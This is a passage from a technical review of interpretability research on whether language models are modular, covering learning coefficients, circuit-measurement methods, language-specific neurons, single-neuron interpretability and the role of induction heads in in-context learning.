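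For language models, the remedy is mostly a proposal. Vaintrob suggests, for example, applying it to the patching experiment in which early layers seemed to integrate all the context and later ones only to post-process it. He would compare the harm patching does to the model's predictions with the loss of degraded models on the same examples. If the two matched for patches in late layers, he would count the description of those layers as complete at that precision. That seems a little generous, because two models can have the same average loss but make their mistakes on different tokens. Comparing the patched and degraded models token by token would be safer, as would using several degraded models, since two of them with the same loss may have lost different circuits.

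It is also unclear which loss to choose. Vaintrob first suggested the gap between the model and a much better one, reasoning that anything smaller is a detail the model has not mastered. He later told readers that this would be much too fine for most current experiments.

### Counting the weights that matter

Langevin sampling also yields the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), which measures how precisely training had to set the weights. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different parameter settings give the same result.

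Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained model's. For small ε, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Halving ε therefore divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying a good enough setting takes λ more bits. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but it can be much smaller in a neural network because many changes to the weights don't change the loss.

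A network with two weights shows why the answer depends on precision. Suppose the weights a and b each lie between −1 and 1, and the loss exceeds its minimum by a² + 0.0001b². If ε is 0.01, b can take any value and only a matters. Halving ε narrows the range of a by a factor of √2, so λ is about 0.5. If ε is 0.000001, both weights matter, and halving ε halves the area of acceptable settings, so λ is 1 and the same network appears twice as complex.

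In theory, λ is the value that this calculation approaches as ε goes to zero. In practice, researchers estimate it at a finite precision with the formula

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights),

where n is the number of training examples. Watanabe's theory recommends setting β to 1/log n. *Dmitry's koan* objects that this choice reflects only the noise from having a finite sample, when other sources of noise may be larger. *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning* instead defines a separate coefficient for each level of precision, based on how much extra complexity a further reduction in error requires. A network then has a whole spectrum of coefficients.

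Some evidence suggests that the estimates track real complexity. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* reports tests on networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons. Among networks that had learned the general rule, the estimate rose in proportion to the modulus, as theory predicts, though it was off by a small constant factor.

### Patterns too faint to register

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, ask which patterns in text affect an LLC estimate. They imagine a table giving the probability of every continuation after every context. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into a sum of simple patterns, or *modes*, ordered by strength. In one large text dataset, a strong mode links "in order", "in response" and "were subjected" to the next token "to". The simplest kind of mode is a pair of tokens that occur only together,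 and its strength is the square root of the pair's probability. A pair with a probability of one in ten thousand has a strength of 0.01, and a pair with a probability of one in a million has a strength of 0.001.

Dropping every mode weaker than some cutoff leaves a simplified version of the language. Chen and Murfet prove that, given enough data and under certain conditions, an LLC estimate will come out nearly the same for the real language and the simplified one. With a constant step size and some small terms omitted, the difference is very likely to be less than

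nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB.

Here A limits how much the dropped modes can change the gradient of the loss, and B limits how much they can change the loss itself. Q and M limit how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the weights move, and γ is the strength of the pull back towards the trained weights. The bound grows with β, so keeping the same guarantee at a higher β requires a smaller A and B, which means moving the cutoff to fainter modes. In effect, β sets the resolution, and rarer word pairs start to count towards the model's complexity as β increases.

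The theorem assumes much of what we would like to know. A and B are small only if the model is insensitive to the faint modes, and Chen and Murfet argue that this is plausible but do not measure it. The bound also requires M to be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 at the settings they used for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They found no estimates of M for large transformers, and the comparable figure for a small image network was 150. They suggest that different settings could raise the limit to around 150, but that would not be enough if M is orders of magnitude larger.

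Even if the conditions hold, the theorem establishes a separation of scales only for the LLC estimate, not for the model's behaviour. Memorising a rare phrase may change a model's behaviour in a way that matters while hardly changing the LLC estimate.

### How attention heads take on different jobs

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply the LLC to parts of a network. They freeze every weight outside one attention head and let the sampler move only that head's weights, which shows how precisely training had to set them. They can also measure the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code. They study a small transformer with two layers of eight heads each and no MLP blocks.

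Early in training, the heads had similar coefficients. Their curves then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape with a clustering algorithm, and the groups matched the types they had assigned based on the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as matching brackets or continuing repeated patterns, ended with low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many fixed phrases ended with high ones. The two induction heads had nearly identical values on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. When the team ablated that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

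This is good evidence that the heads specialise, but whether a head's label is accurate also depends on how exact the explanation must be. To label a head, Wang and colleagues ablated it and examined the 1,000 predictions that worsened most in a sample of 100,000. For one head, bracket patterns accounted for 98% of those 1,000. "Bracket-matching head" therefore describes the head's largest effects very well, but the head might also have many smaller effects of another kind.

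A specialised head can still depend on other heads. By the end of training, the bracket-matching head could close a simple pair of parentheses with little help from the phrase-memorising heads in the first layer. But it needed them for nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, and its predictions got worse when the team disrupted their signals. The coefficient alone would not reveal this dependence, because it is measured with the other heads frozen and so doesn't test what happens when they change. Wang and colleagues also caution that nobody knows the true coefficients for a transformer, and they trust the ranking of the heads more than the values.

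### What the loss hides

All these methods use loss as their measure, and Vaintrob is not sure they should. *Dmitry's koan* notes that many transformers could easily lower their loss by scaling up their largest output scores, which would make their predictions more confident without adding any new ability. Fine-tuning also changes the loss in unpredictable ways. He expects better measures exist for many purposes, and mentions circuit size as one possibility.

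Researchers often measure damage to a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its next-token probabilities before and after the damage. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argues that the same divergence probably means far more destroyed structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. Destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its predictions considerably, while GPT-4 might still get most of the common tokens roughly right with only 5% of its circuits left.

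The percentage of loss recovered has the same weakness. In the earlier illustration, a sparse autoencoder that raised the loss from 2 nats to 3 would still recover 89% of the improvement over blind guessing. Bushnaq prefers to estimate the computing power needed to train a model to the same loss as the damaged one. By his estimate, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually left a model no better than one trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. This measure reflects the damage more accurately, but it relies on curves relating loss to computing power, which are hard to get right. It also still measures structure only through the loss.

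These objections matter for modularity because when circuits interact only on rare text, their interaction has little effect on the average loss, particularly in a strong model. An explanation that recovers 95% of the loss in a small model may therefore miss a very different amount of interaction than one that recovers 95% in a large model.

### What "this circuit is separate" leaves out

Wang's bracket-matching head is roughly separate from the phrase-memorising heads in the first layer on text with simple parentheses, but not on text with nested ones, so a claim that they are separate has to name the text. Like a claim about separation of scales, it also needs a permitted range of changes and a tolerance, and it has to state the precision at which it holds. A checkable version might be: "On text with simple parentheses, replacing the first-layer heads' signals to the bracket-matching head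 with their averages raises the loss on closing brackets by less than 0.01 nats, in the trained model and in copies degraded by 0.1 nats."

Testing both versions of the model would help interpret a failure. If the head depended on the others in the trained model but not in the degraded copies, the dependence would probably be a fine detail, and one could still treat the head as separate at the coarser precision. If the head also depended on the others in the degraded copies, the dependence would be part of how the network matches brackets.

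## How is modularity measured, and why do the measurements disagree?

The test of the bracket-matching head rested on the assumption that an attention head is the right thing to switch off. Anyone who measures modularity first has to decide what can count as a part, such as a neuron, a block of thousands of neurons, or a direction that runs across many neurons. Researchers have made different choices and reached different conclusions, sometimes about the same model.

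### Two functions on the diagonals

Suppose a layer of a network has only two neurons and uses them for two functions, A and B. The first neuron's activity is A + B and the second's is A − B. If A is 2 and B is 1 on some input, the activities are 3 and 1. Later layers can recover both values, because half the sum of the activities is A and half the difference is B.

If we zero the first neuron, the activities become 0 and 1, and the later layers get 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If we zero the second neuron instead, they get 1.5 for both. Either ablation corrupts both functions, so a researcher who ablates single neurons would conclude that A and B are entangled.

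If we plot the first neuron's activity on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis, A lies along one diagonal, where the two activities are equal, and B lies along the other, where they are opposite. To remove A, we subtract 2 from both activities, which leaves 1 and −1. Half the sum is now 0 and half the difference is still 1, so A is gone and B is intact. The two functions are perfectly separable, but each corresponds to a diagonal rather than a single neuron.

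These diagonals are at right angles, but the directions of two functions don't have to be. If the first neuron's activity is A + B and the second's is B, then A lies along the horizontal axis and B lies along a diagonal 45 degrees away. Rotating the graph's axes can't line them up with both functions, because the axes stay at right angles to each other. We would need axes that meet at 45 degrees.

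The usual test of whether two tasks rely on separate parts is the *double dissociation*, which comes from the study of brain damage. Removing one part harms task A but not task B, and removing another part harms B but not A. Either result alone would be weak evidence, since the harmed task might be the harder one and fail first after any damage.

### Clusters and masks

Some early work on artificial networks looked for modules in the weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan and colleagues treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links of different strengths. They divided the graph into clusters with strong links inside and weak links between, which is roughly Simon's near-decomposability applied to weights. Trained networks often divided more cleanly than networks with the same weights shuffled. In *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*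 (2021), Hod and colleagues ablated such clusters to check whether they did distinct jobs, and found that they were often more specialised than random groups of neurons.

Clustering would not find the separate parts in the two-neuron example. Both neurons have strong links to everything that uses A or B, so the graph would have a single cluster.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber used individual weights as their unit. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that removed as many weights as possible while preserving one function. They treated the remaining weights as the part of the network responsible for that function. They found that networks often didn't reuse the same weights when the same function was needed in a different setting. Later work on language models, using much larger units, found nearly the opposite problem.

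### Blocks recur, neurons are specific

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared a coarse unit and a fine one on the same models and tasks. They used five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, a name-tracking task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

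For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every component of the model by its effect on the answer and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The circuit for the task consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and again with individual neurons.

Activation patching would have needed a separate run of the model for every component, so Li and Subramani used two faster methods to estimate its result. EAP-IG takes the change in a component's activity between the original input and an altered one, and multiplies it by the output's sensitivity to that activity, averaged over several steps between the two inputs. RelP replaces the sensitivity with a relevance score, which it calculates layer by layer, backwards from the output.

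They measured two properties of the circuits. *Reuse* is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The *specificity gap* is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. If accuracy on addition drops 40 points when its own circuit is ablated and an average of 38 points when another task's circuit is ablated, the gap is 2 points.

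| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Jaccard overlap between the two methods' circuits for one task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

At the coarse level, a model uses much the same components each time it performs a task, but it uses most of them for other tasks too. At the fine level, a task depends much more on its own neurons than on other tasks' neurons, but few of those neurons recur from one example to the next. In Llama 3.2 3B, an example's circuit contains about 23,000 of the model's 229,376 neurons. With a reuse of 3.9%, only about 900 of these belong to the recurring set. The name-tracking task is an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit did not change the model's accuracy. This fits earlier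 work on a smaller model, which traced the task to attention heads.

Some of the low specificity at the coarse level arises because there are few MLP blocks to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and blocks, so an example's circuit contains about 23 of them. Under EAP-IG, more than 90% of the components in the Gemma circuits were MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Any two sets of 23 blocks drawn from 26 have at least 20 in common, whatever the tasks are. Ablating one MLP block in Llama 3.2 3B also silences 8,192 neurons at once, so it is not surprising if every task suffers.

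The low reuse of neurons may also be weaker evidence against modularity than it seems. A question about frogs and a question about magnets presumably need some different neurons, and the rule that a component must appear in half of the examples would exclude both groups. Li and Subramani found higher reuse for Boolean logic and the colour questions, which probably have the least varied prompts, so the measure may partly reflect how varied the examples are. Li and Subramani suggest that it might be better to define a circuit as a fuzzy set that changes with the input.

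The disagreement between the two methods is harder to dismiss. Jaccard overlap is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, the same as two circuits of 16 components that share six. Yet the circuits that EAP-IG found for two *different* tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The contrast between blocks and neurons appears with both methods, so I would trust it more than any list of a particular circuit's components.

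Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into the components they shared and those only one had. Ablating the exclusive components usually either harmed other tasks as much as the task they came from or did little harm to any. But ablating addition's exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so even heads and blocks can sometimes be fairly specific to a task.

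In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of those in the model, and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani think that such components do general-purpose work that every task needs. General-purpose heads could also explain the overlap in attention heads between related name tasks, which earlier studies treated as evidence of a shared algorithm.

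Sparse autoencoder features, the obvious candidate for a unit that is both consistent and specific, behaved much like neurons on Gemma 2 2B. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, and they recurred only slightly more often.

### Rotating the axes

Heads, blocks and neurons are all units that the architecture defines. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, also allowed parts that run diagonally. They transformed a network's activity into new coordinates, with one group of coordinates for function A, another for function B and a third for everything else. They compared three kinds of transformation:

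- A *permutation* only puts the existing units in a new order, so each part has to be a set of whole units.
- An *orthogonal* transformation rotates the axes, which is enough to find perpendicular diagonals.
- An *invertible* transformation can also stretch and slant the axes, within a limit, so it can find parts that are not at right angles.

Each kind includes the one before it. If only the invertible transformation separates two functions, looking at single units or rotating the axes would not reveal that they are separable.

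The main experiments used small recurrent networks, which process their input one time step at a time. Each had 256 units and learned 11 tasks from neuroscience. Saha and colleagues focused on two tasks that should have little in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. They trained the transformation so that each group of coordinates contained enough information to perform its own task. Then they set one group to zero at every time step and measured the network's accuracy on both tasks.

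They scored the result with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the two ablations target, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops on the tasks they should not affect. For example, suppose that ablating A's coordinates lowers accuracy by 0.60 on A and 0.10 on B, while ablating B's coordinates lowers it by 0.50 on B and 0.05 on A. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

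The result depended on the networks' activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its output. In networks with softplus units, whose output stays near zero when the input is strongly negative, the index was 0.59 for sets of single units, 0.73 after a rotation and 0.70 after an invertible transformation. In networks with tanh units, whose output ranges from −1 to 1, it was 0.00 for single units, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after an invertible transformation. The tanh networks therefore have separable parts that can't be found by looking at single units.

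### Does the transformation find modules or make them?

An invertible transformation of 256 units has 65,536 entries, which might give it enough freedom to produce a dissociation in any network, even one with no separate parts.

Saha and colleagues tested this on ten networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The trained transformations had an average index of 0.26, compared with about 0.001 for random transformations with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for transformations trained on shuffled answers. The index also stayed low, as it should, when one of the 11 tasks was an extended version of another or when two tasks shared their core computation. In these cases it never rose above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings. This is good evidence that the transformation depends on some structure in the network.

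The steady rise from 0.00 to 0.37 to 0.47 is less informative because the procedure partly builds it in. Training for the more flexible transformations starts from the results of the stricter ones, and the software keeps whichever version scored best on a rough measure of how much the ablations hurt their target tasks. A flexible transformation should therefore rarely come out much worse than a strict one. The size of the jump matters more than the order. In the tanh networks, a trained permutation reached only 0.08, compared with 0.37 for a rotation.

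Dividing a network into modules also takes more than separating two functions. Saha and colleagues trained a new transformation for each of the 55 pairs of tasks in a set of 11, and they leave divisions into more than two functions for future work. In a network that is modular in the ordinary sense, a single set of axes should separate all the tasks.

The evidence from language models is weaker because it involved no ablation. Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. They trained a transformation to separate the two, using sentences paired with a paraphrase and with a sentence that has the same grammatical template but different words. They tested it by finding the nearest neighbours of new sentences in each subspace. With an invertible transformation, the nearest neighbour was a grammatical match about a sixteenth as often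 in the meaning subspace as in the grammar subspace. It was a paraphrase about a third as often in the grammar subspace as in the meaning subspace.

This shows that information about grammar and meaning can be sorted into different subspaces, but not that the model uses those subspaces separately. In the motion-and-colour networks, for example, a single direction in the activity accounted for 77% of the variance in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The language test may also have been too easy. Some of the sentences with matching grammar share words such as "through", "their" and "when", and Saha and colleagues averaged each model's activity over all the tokens in a sentence, which would preserve traces of those words.

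Researchers often steer a language model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. So a direction that appears to belong to one function may affect another when its strength changes, or when another direction changes with it.

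### Languages have their own neurons

Separable parts might also exist for some kinds of function but not others. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) applied the same method to two sets of categories. The first set was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The second was four academic subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The three models they studied have 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 939,008 neurons in total.

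For every neuron, the researchers measured the average strength of its activity on each category and calculated each category's share of the total. If a neuron has no preference among four categories, each category's share is 25%. In between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons, one of the languages or code had a share above 60%. No subject had a share above 60% in any neuron of any model. Yet a linear probe could identify the subject of a question from the models' internal activity more than 85% of the time.

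Armstrong and colleagues then ablated the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for each category, and subtracted the increase in loss from ablating the same number of random neurons. Ablating the neurons for a language or for code raised the loss on that category by 1.8 to 3.4 nats on average, depending on the model, and hardly changed the loss on the others. The most extreme case was Chinese in the largest model, Mistral-7B, where the loss rose by 8.58 nats on Chinese text and 0.013 nats on English. An increase of 8.58 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 5,000.

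The subject neurons gave a much weaker result. In one model, removing a subject's neurons harmed that subject 2.4 times as much as the other subjects on average, so the damage was not completely flat, although Armstrong and colleagues describe it that way. For languages and code, the equivalent ratio was at least 37 and sometimes above 500.

Overlap alone would not have revealed this contrast, because it was low in both cases: the Jaccard overlap was below 0.003 between the sets of neurons for different languages and below 0.017 between the sets for different subjects. The method almost guarantees low overlap, because a neuron's shares add up to 100%, so a neuron that strongly prefers one category cannot strongly prefer another. Nearly disjoint sets of neurons are therefore not evidence of separate functions without an ablation test.

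Even the language sets contain neurons that matter for other tasks. Armstrong and colleagues gave the models 150 mathematical word problems written in English. Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. Removing the English neurons had a smaller effect in all three models. With only 150 problems, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the effect of the code neurons is too large and consistent for that. A developer who removed the code neurons to stop a model from programming would also make it worse at mathematics.

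Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese text and code consist largely of different tokens, so training on Chinese adjusts weights that are useful for Chinese and mostly leaves alone those useful for code. Over billions of tokens, this could produce separate groups of neurons. Biology and physics texts are both in English and share much of their vocabulary, so training on them adjusts many of the same weights.

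The account is plausible, but Armstrong and colleagues did not test it by training a model. A direct test would train a model on two subjects with artificially different vocabularies and check whether each subject acquires its own neurons. The paper offers some indirect support. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the Llama model's score on the word problems by 10 points but had almost no effect on Mistral's. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this difference to different amounts of mathematical text in the Chinese training data, but they only presume that the data differed.

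Their measure may also make neurons look more specialised for languages than for academic subjects. For example, a neuron might have an activity of 0.1 on every token in every subject, except that it rises to 5 on one biological term in every 200 tokens of biology. Its average activity on biology is about 0.125, so its share for biology is only 29%, even though it responds strongly only to biology. A neuron that rises from the same baseline to just 1 on every second token of Chinese has a share of 65% for Chinese. Averaging over tokens can therefore hide neurons that respond strongly but rarely, and neurons that specialise in an academic subject might well respond this way.

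This could help explain why Li and Subramani found task-specific neurons while Armstrong and colleagues found no subject-specific ones. Li and Subramani chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, so a neuron that was seldom active could still qualify. Their tasks also differed in both format and content, as addition problems and science questions do. Only the neuron circuits for easy and hard science questions clearly overlapped, and those questions come from the same benchmark and look alike. Both studies may have mainly detected differences in the kind of text.

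### Does each neuron have one job?

For several years, most interpretability researchers doubted that individual neurons were worth studying. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Much of the field therefore turned to sparse autoencoders to separate those concepts.

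Several studies in 2026 challenged this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of sparse autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimated from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood.

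Cammarata thinks most neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures began with one feature and spread to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

He acknowledges how much the 90% depends on definitions. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job depends on how much of the weak activity we include and how broadly we define a job. This is the same problem of precision scale, applied to a single neuron.

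A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, suggests that the weak activity matters relatively little. It studies a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%, though in a strong model a small rise in average loss can accompany considerable damage.

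*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), extended the measurement to 23 models. With the same limit of 2.9%, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Even if each neuron were perfectly clear, there could still be too many for a person to follow. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity came from the router, which had sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. The author had not yet checked for this in the model Tigges and colleagues studied, or tested the 90% estimate.

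*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) redefines a neuron's job to include what it contributes to the output as well as what activates it, because an active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream. By this standard, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and for questions about the author of a Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron raises the probability of "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper.

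These results conflict less with those of Saha and colleagues than the titles suggest. In language models, Saha and colleagues transformed the residual stream, which is the activity a layer passes on, rather than the activity of neurons inside an MLP block. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress extra features into the stream, where space is scarce, but not into the neurons, where the interference would be too harmful. If she is right, a single coordinate of the stream could be meaningless even though most neurons are interpretable. The results from recurrent networks also support this view, because the softplus networks had specialised units, and softplus units resemble the neurons of modern language models more than tanh units do.

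A network need not be modular even if every neuron does only one simple thing, because many functions can share a neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. The "John" neuron has one clear role, but ablating it to remove a fact about hacking tools would also weaken the model's recall of who wrote the fourth Gospel.

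## Are induction heads a self-contained low-level mechanism?

Of the four examples, the induction head is the most likely to work independently of the rest of the network. It continues a repeated pattern whatever the pattern is about, so it should not need any knowledge of names, chess or grammar.

### How a model copies "Dursley"

Suppose a text begins with "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr D". The model receives the surname as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley", so it now has to predict "urs". Elhage and colleagues worked out how two attention heads in different layers do this:

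1. At the first "urs", a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer attends one position back. It adds a record to the residual stream that the preceding token was "D".
2. When "D" appears again, an induction head in a later layer looks for a position whose record matches the current token, and finds "urs".
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position into the stream at the current position, which raises the probability of "urs".

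The same steps then produce "ley". A one-layer model cannot do this because heads in the same layer run at the same time, so the induction head would have no record to read.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token (matching) and make the model more likely to predict that token next (copying). The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on word patterns it learned in training. Researchers often measure only matching, using the average share of a head's attention that goes to the correct token.

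Induction heads look like the best example of a low-level unit that someone could study alone. Their rule is simple, needs only two heads and applies to any tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows how independent the mechanism can be in a toy model, a small two-layer transformer described by 19 quantities, three of which together form an induction head. When only those three could change during training, the head emerged slightly sooner than when all 19 could.

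### A bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training to explain *in-context learning*, the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the text it is given rather than from changes to its weights. They measured it as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th.

In-context learning improved abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve has a visible bump there. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to the same time.

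Olsson and colleagues also ablated induction heads in small models and found that in-context learning greatly decreased. In large models, they relied mainly on induction heads and in-context learning appearing at the same time, which a third change could explain. For example, layers might have begun to work together at that point in many ways, including induction. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLP blocks, but medium and correlational for large models.

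They also suggested that induction heads in large models might match tokens that are similar rather than identical. Such a head could translate a sentence word by word, by finding the current word's equivalent in the other language and outputting a translation of the word after it. If so, the mechanism that copies "Dursley" would also carry out much of a model's abstract processing, and calling it low-level would be misleading.

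### What copying depends on in larger models

An induction head can't do even literal copying on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the head depends on earlier heads to locate the match, and that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLP blocks. The smallest candidate for a separate part is therefore the induction head together with an earlier head.

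The previous-token head, which is the first half of the copying mechanism, can carry information about the kind of word it is recording, which a purely low-level part would ignore. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) broke one such head into smaller components and examined how it attends from "went" back to "John". Some of the components that contributed strongly were specific to names, and ablating them along with some more general components suppressed the attention to the previous token. The head's output mainly recorded that the current token follows a name, in this case John.

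In-context copying may also depend on MLP blocks. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small models and found that ablating the MLP block in the same layer as the top induction head harmed copying about as much as ablating the head, or more. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the block. This is weak evidence that induction heads are not self-contained, because removing a whole MLP block tends to harm many tasks at once.

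Ordinary training also spreads copying over many heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. When models had an extra component dedicated to copying, the rest of the network developed only four induction heads, and the models copied random sequences better. A dedicated component can therefore take over much of the copying. Induction heads in the same model can also handle different kinds of text. Wang and colleagues found that one head had a higher refined learning coefficient on code.

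Heads that do similar work may compensate for one another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that most heads' induction scores changed in the same direction in a model with 14 million parameters, but in a model with 160 million, some heads grew much weaker while others grew stronger. If heads can replace one another, studying a single head may be a poor guide to how much the model depends on induction.

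Bansal and colleagues (2023) removed heads from a language model in order of their ability to copy, starting with the weakest. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), the model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed. Nearly every head can copy to some extent, so induction heads differ from other heads mostly in their prefix matching.

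The description "finds a match and copies" is a simplification. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the same two-layer circuit can make softer predictions, much like older statistical language models that combine evidence from longer and shorter matches. Strict match-and-copy is the limiting case in which the attention weights are very large. At a coarse precision scale, an account of the circuit could describe only copying, but a more exact account would have to include the softer predictions.

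### Learning a task from examples

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model will probably continue with "late", a word it cannot copy from the prompt. Picking up a task from a few examples is called few-shot learning, and it seems to rely on heads whose outputs encode the task. If we average these heads' outputs over many prompts about opposites and add the averages to the model's activity on a new prompt, the model starts giving opposites without any examples. The sum of these averages is a *function vector*, and the heads that produce it are function-vector heads.

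In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. The heads that produced the largest recovery were the function-vector heads.

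Function-vector heads were generally in slightly deeper layers than induction heads. When Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads of each kind, the two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is at most three of about 20 heads. But the induction and function-vector scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high for function vectors. The two groups look more distinct than they are partly because the cutoff is so strict.

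Because of this correlation, ablating the top induction heads can also remove heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, each time sparing the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads, but ablating function-vector heads still reduced it substantially.

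The result was different for the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected this measure more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Together, the results come close to a double dissociation and explain much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who had measured a different kind of in-context learning. However, the separation looks cleaner because the ablations spared heads that rank highly for both functions, which are the heads most likely to connect the two.

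Induction heads remain important for predicting patterns of tokens. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in three models and tested the models on artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had another way to do part of the task.

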